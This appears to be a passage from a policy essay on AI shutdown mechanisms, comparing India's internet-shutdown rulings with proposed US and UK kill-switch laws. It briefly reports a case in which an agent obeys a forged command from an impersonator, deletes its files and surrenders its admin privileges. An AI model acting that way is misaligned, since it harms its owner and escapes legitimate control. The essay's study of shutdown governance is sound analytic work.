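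The government had argued that it lacked the technology to allow selective access. The Indian court replied that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass" to block everything each time. An AI company may also be unable to obey a narrow order. Under the court's reasoning, officials could not keep using missing controls to justify a complete shutdown, and would have to look for another way to limit the damage.

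The court also required officials to publish orders and review them periodically until the government changed the 2017 rules. Those rules had required neither, according to Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*.

But the judgment did not restore Kashmir's internet. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) notes that even a complete shutdown remained lawful if it was temporary, necessary and proportionate. Officials restored some access four days after the judgment. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer interviewed by the press-freedom group CPJ (2020), said the new review requirement had an immediate effect but called the relief temporary and limited.

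Mobile internet stayed slow. In a follow-up case decided in May 2020, petitioners told the Supreme Court of India that officials had not set up a committee to review the orders. The judges referred the dispute to a new committee that included the head of the home ministry, the department responsible for national shutdown orders. Full-speed mobile service returned only in February 2021, about eighteen months after the original shutdown.

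### What changed after the judgment

India limited each internet shutdown order to 15 days in November 2020, and kept that limit when it replaced the rules four years later. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* also require officials to publish each order, define the area and service it covers, and first consider whether other reasonable means would work. The review committee can set an order aside.

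The cap applies to a single order, and the rules do not explicitly prevent officials from issuing another when it expires. They could keep a district offline for a year with

365 ÷ 15 = about 24.3,

or 25 consecutive orders. This is a realistic concern. In the state of Manipur, where a long shutdown began in May 2023, officials repeatedly renewed orders every five days and copied the same reasons into each one, according to SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024*, from an Indian digital-rights group. Short orders help only if someone checks whether the danger still exists. The FRONTIER Act would at least require new findings for each renewal, although the same Secretary would make them.

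Some orders have become narrower. SFLC.in found that orders in Jammu and Kashmir in early 2025 specified phone masts or distances from a location, and distinguished slow from fast mobile data. The justifications were as vague as before, citing "anti-national elements" and misuse of social media. The rules and the judgment may therefore have led officials to describe shutdowns more precisely, but not to explain why they needed them.

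Many officials have also ignored the duty to publish shutdown orders. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that most of the state governments responsible for the 428 shutdowns recorded since 2020 did not release their orders. SFLC.in says that the 2024 rules don't require publication in real time, which is true in that they require publication but set no deadline. When a member of parliament asked about quarterly reports on compliance, the government said it had no plans for any (Department of Telecommunications, *Amendment to Telecommunication, Act 2023*, 2024). A year later, officials in Assam issued a shutdown order under the 2017 rules, which SFLC.in pointed out were no longer in force.

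The number of shutdowns did eventually fall. Access Now counted 121 in India in 2019, the year before the judgment, and 65 in 2025, the lowest number since 2017. That is a decrease of

(121 − 65) ÷ 121 = about 46 percent.

But most of the decrease came long after the judgment. There were still 84 shutdowns in 2024, according to TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms*. The new rules took effect that November and may have contributed to the lower number in 2025, but changes in unrest or in how campaigners learn about shutdowns may have contributed too. A yearly count also doesn't show whether a shutdown cut off mobile data for a few hours in one town or for months across a state.

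The evidence on length is weaker, and there is no good basis for saying that the judgment made Indian shutdowns shorter. Worldwide, 70.8 percent of the shutdowns that the Internet Society recorded lasted a day or less, but this figure does not compare India before and after the judgment. The 15-day cap applies to individual orders, and the total time offline can be much longer, as it was in Manipur.

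Rules might work better for AI, because a shutdown of a major model would be hard to hide and the developer could afford to sue, whereas people in an Indian district may not even be able to find the order that cut off their internet. But India's telephone companies also have lawyers, and it was an editor who challenged the Kashmir shutdown. Similarly, in June 2026, Anthropic negotiated while one of its customers went to court. A law that lets only the developer challenge an order may therefore exclude the people most willing to do so.

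## Whether a prepared shutdown mechanism narrows or widens official action

Both sides of the dispute over AI shutdowns could cite India, where officials now describe more precisely what they cut off but still give vague reasons for doing it. The two sides disagree mainly about what officials will do once a developer can easily stop its own model, and less about whether the developer should be able to. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified remain "dangerously unclear". The answers determine whether better controls make shutdowns smaller or only more frequent.

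### Blunt tools and broad orders

Perez makes the fullest case for preparing a shutdown mechanism. He wants everyone who controls part of an AI system to be able to stop that part. An official could then order them to act against serious, imminent harm, but the order would have to identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. Without such controls, an official who feels obliged to act has only broad measures available.

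The June order against Anthropic supports this argument, because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans. It also supports the reply, because Lutnick apparently wanted both models offline anyway, and a more precise tool does not restrain an official who wants a broad result. The tool does give the company and a judge an alternative to point to, but this helps only if the law requires the official to explain the order. If it does, and the developer can show that it could block the dangerous accounts in ten minutes, the official has to explain why that isn't enough.

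Officials also have their own reasons to prefer a narrow order. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argues that the June order ended up hurting the people who defend computer networks. An official trying to prevent cyberattacks should want those people to keep their tools.

Some supporters of preparation want a switch that covers more than one company. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a hypothetical regulator who must "pull the plug" on several companies at once but has no infrastructure for doing it. It also points out that a developer who notices a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right people. That delay is a real problem, but if an official stopped all the leading models together, most customers would have nothing comparable to use instead. In June, they could fall back on an older model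 or another company's.

A tested list of emergency contacts would prevent much of the delay, but it would depend on goodwill. Perez recalls the voluntary group of security companies and internet registries that fought the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An official's power to order a stop is most useful when a company refuses to respond.

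### Rehearsing the restart

Preparation could also shorten an outage, but a developer's own rehearsals would help little. Negotiation and testing took up almost all of Anthropic's June outage, and restarting the models took very little of it. Officials and developers therefore need to agree in advance on what evidence justifies a restart and who checks it.

Perez would require each order to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. He would also require a plan for interrupting the system, made before its release and binding on every company whose help would be needed to stop it. He notes that Anthropic's recovery followed roughly this course, though no statute required it.

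Officials will probably shut a model down more readily if they know they can bring it back quickly, but a quick restart also reduces the damage that a mistaken order does to customers. Making the shutdown itself easier saves the official trouble without reducing that damage.

### Limits written before a crisis

Congressman Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Rozenshtein, who is much warier of the June order, also wants Congress to write standards and a procedure if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. Lawmakers can negotiate time limits and rights of appeal when there is no emergency, but few would delay a bill during an attack to argue about its expiry date.

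Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Rozenshtein recounts that, days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay for this power when outside assessors find a model's risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company again accepted the power, but only if officials use it through a transparent and fair statutory process.

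But legislatures don't always write tight limits. A South Korean provision from 2020 lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. That trigger is reasonably strict, but Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government could work in a real emergency. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets officials suspend a system after a serious incident "when necessary", which leaves most of the judgement to them.

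Officials may also stretch the limits later. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, objects that the House bill gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk. The objection is half right, because the agency could extend the duty to more companies but could not add to the list of incidents that permit an order. Covering more companies would cost them money, but only a longer list of incidents would expose every customer to more shutdowns. In this bill, the risk of more shutdowns comes mainly from Congress's own wording, because "loss of control" is already so broad that officials would hardly need to stretch it.

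Preparing for a shutdown can be intrusive if the goal is ambitious enough. Barnett and colleagues argue that the infrastructure for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI must exist before anyone needs it, and warn that a halt will otherwise be difficult even if governments want one. Their list of possible measures includes tracking where important researchers are and monitoring their computers. Yet they also count authoritarian control among the dangers of AI that a halt should prevent. A duty to be able to stop a hosted model requires no such surveillance, so someone can reject their programme and still support the duty.

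### Orders that cost the official little

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the US government now has a kill switch for American AI companies "every time a vulnerability surfaces", no matter who reports it. All software has vulnerabilities, so a power that any of them could trigger would have almost no limit. The reasons for a shutdown can also become trivial, as when governments shut down the internet to stop exam cheating.

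Public opinion may also make an AI shutdown politically easy. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. An official who takes a famous model offline might expect public approval, at least until people learn which services depended on it.

But people often don't use a switch even when it is easy to use. Perez describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, although they had nothing to lose by pressing it and needed nobody's permission. He died ten days later.

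The comparison is imperfect because those riders were not responsible for the escalator. An official who declines to stop a model before a disaster will be blamed by name. An unnecessary shutdown may cause losses for thousands of businesses that never find out whether the danger was real. This difference in blame encourages even honest officials with no political motive to issue unnecessary orders.

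One remedy is to penalise unjustified shutdowns, just as railway law makes it an offence to pull an emergency control without reasonable cause. Fining officials personally would probably make them too timid in a real emergency. It would be better to make the department compensate customers for an unjustified shutdown from its own budget.

In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, which would make shutdown easier still. Perez notes that this reverses the default, because the chips stop unless somebody renews their licence. It could help against a developer that hides a dangerous model or ignores an order. But if the government held the licences, an official could shut down a data centre by not renewing them, leaving no order to challenge. A law using such chips would need to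 make renewal automatic unless the official gave written reasons for refusing.

### Threats that never become orders

Officials may get what they want by threatening a shutdown. Anthropic made several commitments to the government before its models became available again. OpenAI protested but delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although Perez found that the request was based only on voluntary agreements.

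Rozenshtein gives two reasons why a company might take such pressure seriously. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already cut its ties with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Neither fact proves that officials were punishing the company, but a developer on bad terms with the administration would have noticed both.

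Officials applied this pressure without a shutdown statute, so a prepared shutdown mechanism cannot have caused it. A well-written statute might even reduce it. If the statute allows a shutdown order only after an incident and requires the order to be proportionate, a developer can refuse a demand to change its model's political answers, knowing that a court would overturn a shutdown imposed for that refusal.

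Timing determines how much that knowledge is worth. Suppose a developer loses $10 million for each day its model is offline and is certain to win in court. If it must wait 45 days for a judge, as it might under the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, it would pay up to

45 × $10 million = $450 million

in concessions to avoid the order. If a judge could suspend the order after seven days, the threat would be worth only $70 million. Early access to a court therefore protects companies that never receive an order at all. A requirement to record informal requests, and publish them later, would help with the pressure that remains.

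### The switch as a target

CyberScoop compares a mandatory shutdown capability to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article concludes that the House bill would build a similar weakness into banks, power grids and water systems.

It concedes that the Clipper Chip put secrets at risk, while a misused shutdown control takes a service offline. The comparison is weaker still because a developer that hosts a model can already refuse every request, so the shutdown duty adds much less to an attacker's opportunities than a new access point in every telephone would. The objection has more force against switches inside chips, or against a government channel to every data centre like the one in the British proposal.

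Forged commands are still a serious danger. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. He wants the system that checks stop commands to be independent of the agent, which should not be able to decide whether a valid command applies to it.

Fine-grained controls create more commands to protect and more staff who can issue them. But an attacker who gains the ability to suspend one account can do far less harm than an attacker who can shut down the whole service. A developer could let one engineer suspend an account and require two, in different offices, to shut down the service.

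The CyberScoop article also questions whether any foreign government would want American agents that an American company must be able to switch off. Since June, foreign governments have known that Washington can cut them off with or without this bill. A law with published grounds and an expiry date might worry them less than a letter that takes effect on a Friday evening. The article's alternatives, including compulsory attack testing and clearer liability, would make emergencies rarer but would not help stop an attack already in progress.

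### Twenty alarms a year

An invented example shows why both sides could be right. Suppose officials receive 20 alarms a year about a widely used model. A full stop costs the public $100 million and a narrow one costs $5 million, and either removes the danger. One alarm has an expected harm of $300 million, nine have an expected harm of $40 million each, and the other ten $2 million each. Officials act when the expected harm exceeds the cost of acting.

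With only a full stop available, the official acts once, on the serious alarm, and the disruption is 100. With narrow controls, ten alarms justify a stop and the disruption is

10 × 5 = 50.

Now suppose that the mechanism makes full stops just as easy to order, and that the official notices only 5 of the 100 they cost because strangers bear the rest. The official orders a full stop on the same ten alarms, and the disruption is

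10 × 100 = 1,000.

An official who noticed no cost at all would act on all 20 alarms and double that figure.

Disruption is only part of the loss, since some alarms go unanswered.

| | Disruption | Harm not prevented | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power to act | 0 | 680 | 680 |
| Full stops only, official counts the whole cost | 100 | 380 | 480 |
| Narrow stops | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Full stops, official counts only 5 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

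On these figures, giving officials an easy full stop is worse than giving them no power at all. But the number of orders is weak evidence of whether officials are abusing their power, because it rises from one to ten in both the best and worst cases. Even if the serious alarm still needed a full stop, the total loss would be only 165.

Narrow controls can still reduce the public's loss even if the official sometimes orders a full stop where a narrow one would do. Each such mistake raises the loss by 95. After four, the loss is 450, still below the 480 that the public would lose with full stops only, but a fifth raises it to 545.

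Narrow controls also limit the damage when an official overestimates danger. Suppose the official counts every cost but overestimates each danger threefold, so that the expected harm from each of the nine moderate alarms appears to be 120. If only full stops are available, the official orders ten, at a total cost of 1,000. With narrow controls, the official orders 20 narrow stops, at a total cost of 100.

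Whether a prepared shutdown mechanism narrows or widens official action depends on which action becomes easier, and for whom. Engineers can make a narrow stop easier for everyone, while a legislature can keep a full stop difficult for an official to order. For example, a law might let an official suspend named accounts immediately but require a judge's approval before a full stop or, in an extreme emergency, within hours after it.

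### Two hundred accounts attacking hospitals

A second invented case shows how each proposal would apply to the same emergency. Criminals in several countries, including the United States, use 200 accounts on a hosted model to break into hospital networks in America and Britain. Other hospitals use the model to summarise medical notes, and their security teams use it to find weaknesses in their systems. The developer is American and meets the thresholds in every proposal. Each proposal has become law as drafted or, for Kennedy's bill, as he described it.

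| | Who may act | How fast | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer, or a judge if the Attorney General sues | Minutes for the developer, much longer for a court | Everything the developer controls, or the 200 accounts if it has built that control | The developer decides, or the court lifts its order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The developer, or the Homeland Security Secretary after a covered incident | Minutes for the developer, perhaps the same day for an order | The 200 accounts, a pattern of use or the whole model | The Secretary lifts the order or a court overturns it; no expiry date |
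| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Minutes | Whatever its switch controls | The developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, or the Commerce Secretary | Minutes for the developer, perhaps the same day for an order | The 200 accounts if the developer can isolate them, or the whole model | After 45 days at most, unless a renewable 90-day order follows |
| UK clause | The Secretary of State | Perhaps the same day | A British data centre or an AI system | No time limit; the operator must first report and prevent a recurrence |
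| Export-control order | The Commerce Secretary | Immediately | Foreigners' access, and in practice perhaps everyone's | The department withdraws it |

The developer could suspend the accounts under its own terms of service before any official had reviewed the first report. Only the AI Kill Switch Act explicitly requires it to have that control. In this case, the duty to have the control matters more than an order to use it, which becomes useful mainly if the developer hesitates or refuses.

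The Homeland Security Secretary might be unable to issue a shutdown order in time. Because the criminals are misusing the model, the clearest ground for an order is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, and an order issued after that much harm would be very late. The Secretary could instead call the attack a loss of control, arguing that the developer never intended its model to pursue such a goal, but that reading would justify an order for almost any crime committed with the model.

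The Commerce Secretary could act earlier under the FRONTIER Act if they foresaw more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. That is plausible if the 200 accounts belong to one gang attacking many hospitals together. If they belong to unrelated criminals, each attack might be too small to qualify.

The British power would work poorly against this attack. Sobel's version lets the minister stop a data centre in Britain or an AI system running there, but the criminals could continue through machines in another country. British hospitals that rely on the local service might lose it while the attack went on. Clement-Jones's version also covers the provider, which could cut off the criminals' accounts everywhere if it chose to cooperate. An export-control order wouldn't stop American criminals unless the developer shut out everybody, as Anthropic did.

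Suspending the 200 accounts may not be enough either. The criminals can open new ones, so the developer may have to block a pattern of use. Suppose that its filter catches all 200 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other million accounts:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000.

Of the 1,200 suspended accounts, 1,000 would then belong to innocent people. Many of those might belong to hospital security teams, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A researcher quoted by the R Street Institute said the testers behind the June order were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

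Stopping the model also leaves the intruders inside the networks. The hospitals would still have to replace stolen passwords and remove any programs left behind.

A full stop would leave the hospitals without the model during that work. Perez proposes that hospitals be required to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, for example. That would make any of these orders less dangerous, including a mistaken one.

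A security team suspended by mistake would have to rely on the developer to correct the error. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that took three days to find the mistake would miss the petition deadline, and the team could stay suspended until the Secretary changed the order or a court intervened.
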